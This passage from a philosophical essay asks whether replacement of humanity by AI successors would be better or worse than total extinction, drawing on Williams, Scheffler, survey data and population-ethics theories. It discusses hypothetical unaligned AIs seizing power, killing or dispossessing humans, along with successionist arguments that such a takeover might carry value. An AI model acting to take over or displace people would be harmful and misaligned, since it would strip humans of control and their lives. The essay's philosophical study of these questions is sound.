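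Barnett answered that our grandchildren's values will also differ from ours, and that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. The commenter expected to have more in common with future humans than with an AI, because humans share more background. Barnett thought an AI could arrive at utilitarianism anyway, since "create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea. The commenter thought people become utilitarians partly because they have empathy and feel pleasure and pain, capacities an AI might lack.

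The model is about whether humans or AIs should be in control, and it has a different implication for total extinction. If nobody follows us, your values get no weight, so even a one-in-a-million weight under AI control would be more.

### How much value, compared with human control?

Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms might recover 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to build an aligned one. He said that with more thought his estimate could fall to 0% or rise above 90%.

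In another exchange, one participant estimated that AIs that had taken over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control, while aliens would achieve 50–90%. The participant thought that AIs trained to pursue reward ruthlessly could end up with stranger values than creatures that evolved in a position like ours. An opponent considered this bizarre, since AIs learn from our data and aliens do not. But the opponent estimated that an unaligned AI built immediately would achieve 15% of the value of an aligned one, which is within the first participant's range for AIs. The two estimates measure slightly different things, because the opponent also gave particular weight to the people and communities that exist now.

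All of these estimates are well above zero. If they are right and nobody else would ever use the universe, replacement is much better than total extinction and much worse than survival. But they are only guesses. The participant who gave the range of 10–30% had spent about a day on the question.

The range also applies only to AIs that seize power against their makers' intentions. Such an AI is probably not the kind its makers were trying to build, and its other values may have gone wrong too. Barnett's unaligned AIs include systems that people have worked hard to align with only partial success. A system like that might take over peacefully as the human population shrank, and we could reasonably expect a better future from it than from one that had killed everybody.

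### The cosmopolitan reply

Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost nothing of value from a superintelligence built with today's methods, but not because they value only humans. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they describe their values as cosmopolitan, meaning that they care about the welfare of all minds, including those that run on transistors and want nothing that we want. They also hope humanity will build a superintelligence someday.

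Yudkowsky and Soares argue that respecting alien values is consistent with objecting to an AI that acts on its own, because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan themselves. The first superintelligence would probably want all the resources within its reach, and would leave no room for other civilisations or points of view. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the problem that a tolerant society may not survive if it tolerates those who want to abolish it. A diverse civilisation might even welcome a few minds that did not care about diversity, as long as none of them had absolute power.

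Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an engineer is confident that an AI's values will be complex and considers this good news. The AI then kills everyone and uses the stars to fill galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human, and their dances satisfy drives that the AI picked up in training. The shows are complex, in that no two of the puppets' utterances are the same. But no one is watching them, and the AI, which never had feelings, has long since taken itself apart.

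The parable gives a good reason to doubt that training on human data is enough, because an AI could learn to reproduce the outward form of human life without the experiences. It doesn't show how likely this is. The claim about most possible minds doesn't either, because developers don't pick minds at random from all the possible ones. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that training will produce strange goals, and Barnett needs to show that it will produce fairly familiar ones, but nobody has yet observed how a superintelligence acts when it is free to do what it wants.

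If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, replacement is no better than total extinction in terms of our successors' welfare. In the parable it is worse, because the AI also burns the young alien civilisations it finds on its way.

### Value with nobody to enjoy it

Someone who values things other than welfare might still find value in a universe without consciousness. One commenter on Barnett's essay looked for a value that did not depend on any species and suggested "created complexity", including art and large numbers of diverse computing systems. By that standard, the galaxies of puppet shows would be a very good future, which most people will probably see as a reason to doubt the standard.

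In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that beauty has value even if no one ever sees it. He asked his readers to imagine two unseen worlds, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. But even if Moore was right, this does not clearly make replacement better than extinction. If a pandemic killed everyone, the Earth would still have its forests and coral reefs, and the universe would still have its stars and nebulae. An AI that took all of this apart for energy and materials might make the universe uglier.

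Knowledge is a better reason to prefer replacement. A universe with no intelligent life contains no knowledge, while even an AI devoted to making paperclips would study physics and might learn things that humans never would. But if the AI is unconscious, its knowledge matters only if knowledge can be good without anyone experiencing it, which Erler's example of the sleepwalker makes doubtful.

Our memory and culture might also survive. One of Christiano's readers, like the forum author who wanted a record of us to last, took comfort in the permanent mark humanity would leave through a paperclip AI. Another reader found this hard to understand. People often care about what happens after their death for the sake of someone they love, but this reader had never heard of anyone caring what happened after everyone was dead.

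Some people evidently care whether humanity leaves a mark on the universe, but they may want more than a mark. An AI that only wanted paperclips would have little reason to keep our poems once it needed the storage space. An AI that kept them because it loved them would carry on our culture. But it could probably love them only if it was conscious, and its own welfare would then be a stronger reason than the survival of our culture to prefer it to an empty universe.

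## Does being replaced wrong humanity in a way that dying out does not?

Some people value humanity itself, not only the welfare of whoever exists. This gives them a reason to prefer human survival to replacement by AI, but it doesn't yet give them a reason to prefer total extinction to replacement, because humanity is gone in both cases.

Suppose the loss of humanity counts as −*L* and the successor's future has the value *V*, as before. Total extinction is then worth −*L* and replacement is worth *V* − *L*, so they differ by *V*, however large *L* is. For total extinction to be better when *V* is positive, replacement must bring a further loss, *W*, that total extinction does not, and *W* must be greater than *V*.

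There are three main candidates for *W*: our own creation might kill and dispossess us, the people who helped build it might be complicit, and a usurper might spoil a legacy that dying out would leave intact. For each, it matters whether it makes the outcome worse or only makes somebody's act wrong. A surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others leaves more people alive, but most of us think he acts wrongly. We can't simply subtract that kind of wrongness from *V*, and someone who hears about the case afterwards need not wish that the five had died too.

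### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote a well-known defence of loyalty to our species, *The Human Prejudice*, published after he died in 2003. He starts by denying that the universe has a point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. Human beings are important to us, and he thinks that is all we need to claim when we put them first.

Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams argues that the two work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they cited false claims about intelligence or character. But when we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help simply because they are human. If we tried to justify this by citing language or culture, we would have to explain why those are better than the amazing things insects do. Williams thinks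 we could only answer that they matter more to us.

He also objects to the impartial observer many utilitarians imagine, a being who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He writes that taking on all the suffering in the world for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that if we let it guide us, we would annihilate the planet.

Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are reasonable, kind and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some cultural peculiarities, and humanity splits into collaborators and resisters. In a harsher version, the aliens conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. The collaborators accept only moral principles that they could share with any rational being, so they could not be sure that any hesitation about being removed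 wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" He ends by admitting that there are many things to loathe about human beings, but says that "their sense of their ethical identity as a species is not one of them". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) calls this line memorable.

If we put AI systems in the place of the aliens, this is a good answer to Larry Page and Derek Shiller, who both want humans to give way to better minds. But the resisters in the story still have a humanity to save. Suppose instead that an incurable disease will kill everyone within a year, and the aliens ask whether they may move in afterwards. People could refuse, but "Defend humanity" would no longer be a reason to, because humanity would die out either way. Williams doesn't discuss this case, but he thinks our own point of view is the only one we have,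 so he would presumably tell us to ask what we care about now. Some of us might care about having successors.

### Is it speciesism to prefer nothing?

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu thinks the difference between speciesism and racism is an accident. He argues that racists could have treated race as a reason without inventing facts to support it, and humanists could have offered bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admits the difference doesn't prove that prejudice in favour of humans is innocent.

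Grau's more important reply is that people who value consciousness or rationality instead of humanity can't justify their view any better. If someone asks why those properties matter, they can say only that the properties matter to us, and being human matters to us too. Savulescu thinks they can also say that suffering is bad whatever anyone cares about. The dispute then depends on whether there are reasons that don't depend on what people care about, which philosophers have not settled.

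Even if Grau is right, his view gives little support to preferring an empty universe over one full of happy machines. Partiality usually benefits somebody, as when a parent feeds her own child before a stranger's, but no human gains anything if the universe is empty after we are gone. Someone who prefers it empty only because the newcomers would not be human is more like a childless man who burns down his house so that strangers can't live in it. Grau's position doesn't require this preference. He holds that being human can count morally, without saying how much, and he allows that a non-human could sometimes have a moral status equal to ours or higher.

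The man with the house would have a better case if the strangers had done something to him.

### Families and forests

Nina Panickssery, who opposes successionism, compares her loyalty to humanity with her loyalty to her family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She concedes that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, but says her objection rests on a preference for her own kind rather than on such a definition.

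She does not object to gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. Chimpanzees could accept evolving into humans on these terms, but not a scenario in which they raised llamas for meat and the llamas became very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet.

A reader objected that biology also gave him a wish to hurt people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress. Another reader thought this a bad comparison because love of family, unlike vindictiveness, mostly doesn't interfere with our other aims. The first reader replied that a preference for humans could interfere too, if it left no room for other happy minds. But they were disagreeing about replacement as an alternative to survival. If humanity were going to end anyway, Panickssery says she would understand people who took comfort in the thought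 that the AIs, at least, would continue.

In another recent essay against successionism, a man walking in a forest meets a "forest successionist" who offers to replace the trees with plastic ones that are greener and more varied, and the birds with drones. The stranger promises more of every quality the walker names. The author thinks the walker is entitled to say that he likes real trees, and that people are likewise entitled to want a human future without proving that it is optimal. One critic replied that AI companies and AIs could claim the same entitlement to pursue whatever they happen to want. Another said that he felt no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation.

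The forest story also changes if the forest will burn down whatever anyone does. Plastic trees would be a poor substitute, but someone who loved the forest wouldn't have to prefer the ashes. He might prefer the ashes if he found the plastic trees a mockery of the forest, or if the people selling them had started the fire.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why successionist ideas spread. He argues that people find it painful to watch AI advance while believing that it may end in disaster, and that an ideology that makes our replacement seem noble or inevitable relieves the pain. If he is right, people in the industry should be suspicious of how attractive they find the idea. The thought that at least something will follow us could be comforting for the same reason, though that wouldn't make it false.

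### Killed by our own creation

Suppose an old man has a lodger. In one case, the lodger poisons him and lives in the house for another forty years. In the other, the lodger poisons him, then accidentally drinks from the same glass and dies, leaving the house empty. The murder is equally wrong in both cases, so if the first is worse, it must be because the murderer gets the house.

Many people find being replaced by our killer worse than dying out. In 1889, in *Riggs v. Palmer*, New York's highest court decided that a young man who had poisoned his grandfather could not inherit under the grandfather's will. The court gave the property to the dead man's daughters rather than having it destroyed. A rule against profiting from murder works well when somebody else can have the property, or when it might deter the next murderer. If an AI has killed everyone, no humans are left to inherit or to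 protect. One could still think that justice requires the murderer to get nothing, even if that leaves a universe with nobody in it, but that is a lot to give up for a punishment.

It is also unclear whether an AI could deserve punishment. Williams quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who said of an attacking tiger that he would defend against it "not my right, but myself". If the AI is like the tiger, it wrongs nobody when it kills us, though its makers may have wronged us by releasing it. If it is a responsible agent, it can be a murderer, but the AIs that live a thousand years later may be different individuals who had no part in the killing. Similarly, much of the world's land belongs to people whose distant ancestors took it by force, and we can condemn the conquest without thinking it would be better if the land were now empty.

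AI systems could dispossess people without killing anyone. They might take over the economy and government against the wishes of most people, who would then live out their lives comfortably but powerless and have no children. This would wrong those people while they were alive, and it would wrong them just as much if the machines stopped working the day after the last human died, leaving total extinction. If people had instead freely handed over their affairs and chosen not to have children, the machines would have stolen nothing and would be more like heirs.

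So the wrong of killing or dispossessing us lies mostly in what someone does to living people. That is a very strong reason not to do it and to stop others from doing it. It is a much weaker reason to think that, once it has happened, the world is better if the AI that killed us breaks down.

### Helping to build the replacer

Someone who works on the AI that replaces us may share the blame. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make faster progress. A utilitarian would tell him to accept. Williams thinks this overlooks that each of us is responsible for what we do ourselves in a way that we aren't for what others do.

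An AI engineer could refuse a job for George's reasons, and a biologist could refuse for the same reasons to work on a virus that might kill everyone and leave no successor. Complicity is a reason not to take part in either disaster, so it doesn't show which is worse. It would make replacement worse than total extinction only if helping to create a successor betrayed humanity in a way that helping to kill everyone did not.

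In one variation, a pandemic has already doomed humanity, and an engineer can switch on a peaceful AI civilisation before she dies. She kills nobody and takes nothing from anyone who could still use it, so she does not seem complicit in any wrong. In another, an AI is killing everyone but has a fault that will shut it down within a year, and the engineer can repair it. She may well feel that repairing it would be collaborating with a murderer. If the AIs in both variations would go on to have equally good lives, her reluctance must be about her own act. She could refuse to repair the machine and still admit, as George could, that the world would go better if somebody else did it.

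### What becomes of our legacy

The argument from legacy is more promising, because it is about how things turn out. Much of the material for it comes from *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), in which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also borrows from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everybody has become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that in either case many people would see little point in trying to cure cancer, improving institutions or even writing books. He infers that the value we find in much of what we do now depends on assuming that others will live after us. In this respect, he argues, the survival of strangers who aren't yet born matters more to us than our own.

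Scheffler's two scenarios contain no successors, so they don't show how people would feel about being succeeded. But his explanation suggests that people's feelings would depend on their projects. A cancer researcher would take no comfort in successors who had no bodies and so couldn't get cancer. A mathematician might be glad that somebody would continue her work, and a novelist might be glad of conscious readers, even electronic ones. On this account, successors who cared about what we cared about would be better than none.

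A successor might be worse for humanity's legacy than no successor at all. The novelist Terry Pratchett wanted nobody to publish his unfinished books, and in 2017 the manager of his estate had a steamroller crush the hard drive that contained them. He evidently preferred no book to one that wasn't properly his, and somebody could feel the same about civilisation. If we died out now, humanity would have been a species that composed music, worked out the age of the universe and then died, perhaps through its own fault. If we built an AI that filled the galaxy with something horrible, everything we had done would be part of the history that led to it.

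Humanity's physical traces matter too. If humanity died out without a successor, its buildings would crumble, but the footprints on the Moon could last for millions of years. An AI that replaced humanity might take the Moon apart for raw materials, destroying the footprints.

Unlike complicity, a spoiled legacy makes the outcome itself worse, at least for people who think that what happens after we die can affect how well our lives and projects went. Williams gives this view little support. He approves of a fable by Nietzsche in which clever creatures on a small planet invent knowledge, then die when their star goes out, and it is as though nothing had happened. If so, a legacy that nobody knows about is hardly intact in any sense that matters. Even if legacies matter, a successor can improve ours as well as ruin it. An AI that loved our music and treated others well would reflect well on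 us as the species that gave rise to it. The argument therefore favors total extinction only over replacement by successors who would disgrace us, and most of those successors would have futures that are bad for other reasons too.

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) gives a different reason to care about humanity's future. Frick thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because of the happy lives it contains. On his view, we should respond to that value by keeping humanity going, which doesn't require creating as many people as possible. But humanity ends whether it dies out or is replaced, so Frick's principle, like Williams's loyalty, doesn't make either outcome worse than the other without a further premise.

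What we should add depends on why humanity has this value. Frick mentions capacities such as language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and the ability to create art and science. If it is good that such capacities exist, and an AI civilisation had them, replacement would preserve part of what we lose in total extinction. If the value belongs to a particular species with a particular history, no AI can preserve it, and the two outcomes are equally bad in this respect. Neither reading makes total extinction better. People who regret that English replaced Cornish as the everyday language of Cornwall don't wish that Cornwall had been left with no language, although the Cornish people, unlike humanity in these scenarios, survived the change.

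Loyalty may even count in favour of a successor. A couple without children might leave their house to a friend's daughter because she will remember them and look after the garden. One of Panickssery's readers thought we might create beings whom people would love as they love their grandchildren, but said he would want to meet them before accepting them. That condition seems sensible, but an AI that takes over by force will not let us apply it.

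### What people say when asked

No published survey appears to have asked people to rank total extinction against replacement by AI. The nearest evidence is *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which tested Derek Parfit's comparison of catastrophes on the public. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. The study counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

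Other groups answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to think about the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised a wonderful future if humanity survived. The researchers also put the original and the wonderful-future versions to Oxford students and to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad:

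| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths unless something draws their attention to the future. The British results for sterility support this, but the American increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

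None of the versions included an AI successor. In the version with the wonderful future, participants were told that after extinction no humans would ever live again and all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Replacement could separate those losses, since an AI might keep the knowledge and some of the culture. We can't tell from the answers which loss participants minded more.

More recent research has the same gap. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples and one Chinese sample, conducted between 2022 and 2024. Between 66% and 70% of participants said that human extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 7–9% said good, and the rest said neither. The 2024 survey defined extinction as meaning that "no human being will ever live anymore", which is true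 of both total extinction and replacement. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people who die. A successor might preserve some of the progress, but it would not lessen the pain, and philosophers disagree about whether it would count as a future generation.

Surveys that do mention AI tend to measure how likely people think it is to wipe us out. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought this likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could hold any view about whether it would be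 better for the AI to survive afterwards.

Researchers could find out by adding a fourth outcome to Schubert's three outcomes, in which the catastrophe kills everyone and AI systems carry on. They would need at least two versions, one with conscious, happy machines and one with machines that feel nothing, because people who love humanity equally might respond differently to each.

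## How do theories of population ethics rank the two outcomes?

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Comparing replacement by AI with total extinction is an extreme case, because the AI minds in the first outcome never exist in the second.

### Three families of views about extinction

Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views about human extinction into three families. Nearly everyone in all three agrees that extinction is bad at least to the extent that people suffer or die early, but they disagree about the state of being extinct.

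On an equivalence view, human extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. Torres, who holds this view with some qualifications, imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would see nothing wrong with this. If the AI instead killed more than 8 billion people within a week, that would be the worst catastrophe possible. Torres adds that the killing could hurt more than other disasters because nobody could take comfort in the thought that it wasn't the end of the world.

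On a further-loss view, it is also bad that humanity is gone, for instance because happy people never get to live or because our science stays unfinished. Even voluntary childlessness would then be a tragedy if everyone chose it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

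Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than our continued existence, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to nature. Most of them still condemn killing, so they would think it horrific for an AI to murder everyone, even though they would consider the resulting extinction an improvement.

Torres defines the families by comparing extinction with survival, so the families don't settle whether extinction is better or worse than replacement. An equivalence theorist who doesn't regret humanity's absence can still care whether the AIs that follow are in agony. A further-loss theorist may be glad if AIs finish our science. A pro-extinctionist who wants suffering to end has little reason to welcome conscious successors, and one who wants to save the biosphere would object to AIs that turned it into factories. To rank the two outcomes, we need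 a theory of how the successors' lives count.

### A worked example

Suppose that 120 billion (1.2 × 10¹¹) humans have ever lived, each with a lifetime welfare of +2. Zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In every case humanity ends in the same way and at the same time, nobody else exists in the universe, and we leave out animals for now. The welfare numbers are invented. After total extinction there is nothing. Replacement could lead to one of three futures:

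- In future A, there are a trillion (10¹²) AI minds at +1.
- In future B, there are the same trillion minds and another 100 billion (10¹¹) at −5.
- In future C, there is an AI civilisation with no conscious minds.

| View | What makes an outcome better | A compared with extinction | B compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | A larger sum of welfare | Better (+1 trillion) | Better (+500 billion) |
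| Critical-level | A larger sum after subtracting 0.5 for each life | Better (+500 billion) | Worse (−50 billion) |
| Average | A higher average among all who ever live | Worse (2 falls to 1.11) | Worse (2 falls to 0.61) |
| Simple person-affecting | People who exist anyway do better | No difference | No difference |
| Asymmetry, simplest form | Less misery in miserable lives, while extra happy lives count for nothing | Neutral | Worse (−500 billion) |
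| Negative utilitarian | Less suffering | Worse, unless the minds never suffer | Worse |

If only conscious beings have welfare, Future C adds no welfare to the world, good or bad, so it ties with extinction on all of these views.

### The total view

The total view is the simplest further-loss view. To apply it, we multiply the number of minds by their average welfare. In B, the happy minds add a trillion and the miserable ones subtract 500 billion, for a total of 500 billion.

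The total view also explains why Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be much worse than one that kills 99% of people. Suppose that each of 8 billion people would lose 1 unit of welfare by dying early. The 99% war then destroys about 8 billion units. If the survivors would have had a trillion descendants at +2, killing the survivors as well removes another 2 trillion. If AIs took over, they would make up half of that loss in future A and a quarter even in future B.

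The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the repugnant conclusion. As Greaves puts it in *Population axiology*, for any outcome, however good, there is a better one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Parfit describes such lives in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* as containing only "muzak and potatoes". A hundred trillion AI minds at +0.1 would add 10 trillion units, five times as much as a trillion human descendants at +2, so on the total view it would be better for those minds to replace us than for us to survive. Many people will find that hard to accept, but it is no reason to prefer an empty universe, because there is nothing repugnant in thinking that a barely good life is better than none.

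The verdict on B is easier to dispute, because it assumes that a unit of misery is as bad as a unit of happiness is good. If misery counted double, the 100 billion miserable minds would cancel out the trillion happy ones, and if it counted for more than that, extinction would be better. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that prioritarianism gives misery more weight than happiness. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they think a bad life makes the world worse by more than an equally good life makes it better.

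Mogensen also discusses a version of the total view that could make B look better. It ranks outcomes first by higher goods, such as autonomy and understanding, and uses ordinary pleasures and pains only to break ties. If the happy minds in B had any higher goods, no number of minds with merely unpleasant lives could make B worse than extinction. Mogensen suggests that someone might compare the best human lives with the lives of broiler chickens in this way, if the chickens' lives are only slightly bad. The idea is much less plausible if −5 stands for something like torture.

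In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered capping the value that extra happy people can add within any one period, while leaving the badness of suffering unlimited. He found that the verdict would then depend on when people live. Suppose the cap is 400 billion units per century. If all the minds in B live in the same century, the happy ones add only 400 billion and the miserable ones subtract 500 billion, so B is worse than extinction. If the same minds are spread evenly over ten centuries, the value added by the happy ones never reaches the cap, and B is better than extinction by 500 billion. Parfit could not believe that timing made such a difference. The problem would matter in practice for AI minds, which might run so fast that a whole civilisation fitted into one century.

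### Critical levels

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the critical-level view in the 1980s and 1990s, partly to avoid the repugnant conclusion. On this view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level *c*, so we subtract *c* from each life's welfare before adding up. At *c* = 0.5, each happy mind in A contributes 0.5 and each miserable mind in B contributes −5.5, which is just enough to make B worse than extinction.

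The ranking depends heavily on the critical level, *c*. B is better than extinction only if *c* is below about 0.45, and A is better only if *c* is below 1. If *c* were 1.5, a trillion decent lives would count as much worse than extinction, even though none of the people living them would regret being born.

Short lives do especially badly on critical-level views. Mogensen takes an example from Robin Hanson, who imagines an economy of scanned human brains running on computers. Copies that exist for a few minutes or hours to do a single task would do most of the work. An hour can hardly contain enough good to reach a critical level designed for whole human lives. A trillion such copies at +0.1 each would add 100 billion units on the total view but subtract 400 billion at *c* = 0.5.

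How we count AI minds also matters. Ten copies at +0.1 contribute −4 if they are ten individuals, but +0.5 if they are ten episodes in one individual's life. The philosopher Thornley argues that minds that split are a problem for critical-level views for this kind of reason, and AI minds would be easy to copy.

The main objection to critical-level views is the sadistic conclusion, that adding miserable lives can be better than adding happy ones. At *c* = 0.5, a trillion minds at +0.4 count as −100 billion and 10 billion minds at −5 count as −55 billion, so it would be better to be replaced by the miserable minds. Extinction ranks above both, so the objection doesn't directly affect its place in the ranking. But extinction ranks above the trillion mildly happy minds only because the view subtracts *c* from each life's welfare, which is also why those minds rank below the miserable ones. Anyone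 who rejects the sadistic conclusion should therefore also distrust the ranking of extinction above the mildly happy minds.

### The average view

On the average view, both A and B are worse than extinction because the AI minds are worse off on average than humans were. A civilisation of AI minds would be better than extinction only if its average welfare were above 2.

The average view also leads to the sadistic conclusion, and in a worse form. If 10 billion minds at −5 replaced us, they would lower the average from 2 to 1.46, whereas the trillion happy minds in A would lower it to 1.11. On the average view, the 10 billion miserable minds are therefore the better outcome. Parfit rejected the view as implausible and compared two hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years, and in the other, ten million people suffer equally for fifty years minus a day. On the average view,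 the hell with ten people is worse because each of them suffers one day longer.

Another difficulty is that the value of our successors depends on how well people lived long before anyone could build them. If past humans had averaged +0.5 instead of +2, future A would be better than extinction, even with the same AIs. Historians can't determine which number is right, and most of those 120 billion people lived without modern medicine.

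Animals make this problem much worse. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas show that when a very large population exists whatever we do, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with *c* set at that population's average. Most creatures with welfare that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and many may have had bad lives. Suppose a thousand trillion past animals had an average welfare of −0.1. Then A and B would both raise the average, so the average view would rank both above extinction. It would also rank adding a trillion AI minds at −0.05 above extinction, although none of them would have a life worth living.

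Most philosophers find it absurd that adding bad lives could improve the world by raising average welfare, but the public may be less sure. Mogensen reports a 2022 study in which he and his colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare concrete populations. Participants tended to think it good to add unhappy people if this raised the average, even when those people's lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When asked the question in the abstract, people leaned slightly the other way.

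Variable value theories, which Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed in the 1980s, behave like the total view when few people have lived and like the average view when many have. One simple version divides total welfare by *N* + *k*, where *N* is the number of people who ever live and *k* determines how soon extra people stop mattering much. Extinction scores 1.85 and A scores 1.10 if *k* is 10 billion, but extinction scores 0.21 and A scores 0.58 if *k* is a trillion. A is better than extinction if *k* is above 120 billion, and B is better if *k* is above about 408 billion, but there is no obvious way to find out what *k* is.

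### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist regardless of which outcome occurs. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The AI minds in A and B exist only if replacement happens, so they don't meet this condition. Past humans are equally well off in every case. A simple person-affecting view is therefore indifferent between the outcomes.

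On this view, how present people fare along the way still matters. If AI systems cured diseases and looked after the last generation, replacement would be better than a lonely decline without machines, even if B followed. If AI systems instead killed everyone this year, almost any slower route to extinction would be better, even if those systems went on to create future A.

The most serious objection to counting only people alive today is that it ignores too much. Greaves asks us to compare two futures with entirely different inhabitants, one blissful and one hellish. On this view the two are equally good, which she calls obviously absurd. It would also make no difference whether the AI minds that replaced us were at +10 or −5. Greaves finds few serious defenders of this version. Others count only people who would exist whichever option we chose, but no AI mind would exist after total extinction,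 so the result here is the same.

Some philosophers count only those who actually exist at some time, so their ranking depends on which outcome happens. If A came about, its trillion minds would count, and A would be better than extinction as long as we treat never existing as a welfare of zero. If extinction came about, those minds would never exist and so would not count, which means extinction would be no worse than A.

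The nonidentity problem, which Derek Shiller used in his case for replacement, causes similar trouble. The victims of the risky energy policy that Parfit describes in *The Further Future* would never have been born without it. If engineers built the minds in A when they could have built different minds at +10, no mind in A could complain that this choice made it worse off. A theory that can't rank possible successors is not a good guide to whether having any would be better than having none.

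A more elaborate version adds up how far each person who exists falls short of the best life open to them, and ranks the outcome with the smallest total shortfall highest. If A and extinction are the only options, they tie. But if the engineers could have given the same trillion minds +2 each, the minds in A fall short by a total of a trillion units. Nobody falls short in an empty universe, so A becomes worse than extinction only because it could have been better. Greaves notes that it seems implausible to avoid creating people with very good lives for that reason.

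Thornley points out that the ranking on person-affecting views also depends on who counts as the same person. If a woman survives being uploaded to a computer, replacement may be better for her than extinction, which on these views is a reason to prefer it. If the upload is only a copy, she dies in both outcomes, and the copy's happiness is no reason to prefer replacement.

### The asymmetry

Many people think it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. If they are right, the trillion happy minds give us no reason to prefer A to extinction, while the 100 billion miserable minds count against B. The philosopher Nils Holtug made a similar argument about human survival. Among billions of future people, a few would surely be miserable. If their misery counts and everyone else's happiness doesn't, it seems better to let humanity die out.

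Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a bad change and a neutral change must add up to a bad one. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might doubt this, because "neutral" here must mean that A is neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor equally good. If "neutral" meant "equally good", A would be exactly as good as extinction whether its minds had lives at +1 or at +2, so giving every one of them a better life would make no difference.

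Suppose we could create two minds at +1. That would be neutral, so it would not be worse than creating nobody. If we instead gave one mind −1 and the other +5, the gain of 4 would seem to outweigh the loss of 2, so this outcome would be better than two minds at +1. But then this outcome can't be worse than creating nobody, even though one of the minds has a bad life.

We can try the same argument on B. Imagine that all 1.1 trillion minds had +0.4 instead. These lives are all good, so this future is not worse than extinction. To get from there to B, a trillion minds gain 0.6 each and 100 billion lose 5.4 each, which is a net gain of 60 billion units. If a larger sum makes a future better, B is better than the equal future and therefore not worse than extinction. This is harder to believe than it was with two minds, because each victim in B loses nine times as much as each of the others gains,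 and ends up in misery. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can deny that B is better than the equal future, and still hold that B is worse than extinction.

Mogensen's argument also weakens the case for replacement in one respect, because neutral additions can cancel good things too. Suppose one person's welfare rises from 5 to 6 while a new person comes into existence at +1. This can't be better than the first person existing alone at 5, because it is worse than two people at 5 each, and adding a second person at 5 would only be neutral. Someone who accepts the asymmetry might therefore agree that AIs would carry on our science, and that this would be good, but be unable to conclude that A is better than extinction.

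### Views that put suffering first

According to negative utilitarianism, the better outcome is the one with less suffering. Others built the theory on the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that pleasure can't outweigh pain, though Popper later rejected it. On this view, B is clearly worse than extinction. A is probably worse too, because a life can be good on balance and still contain suffering. If each mind in A had 3 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, A would add 2 trillion units of suffering.

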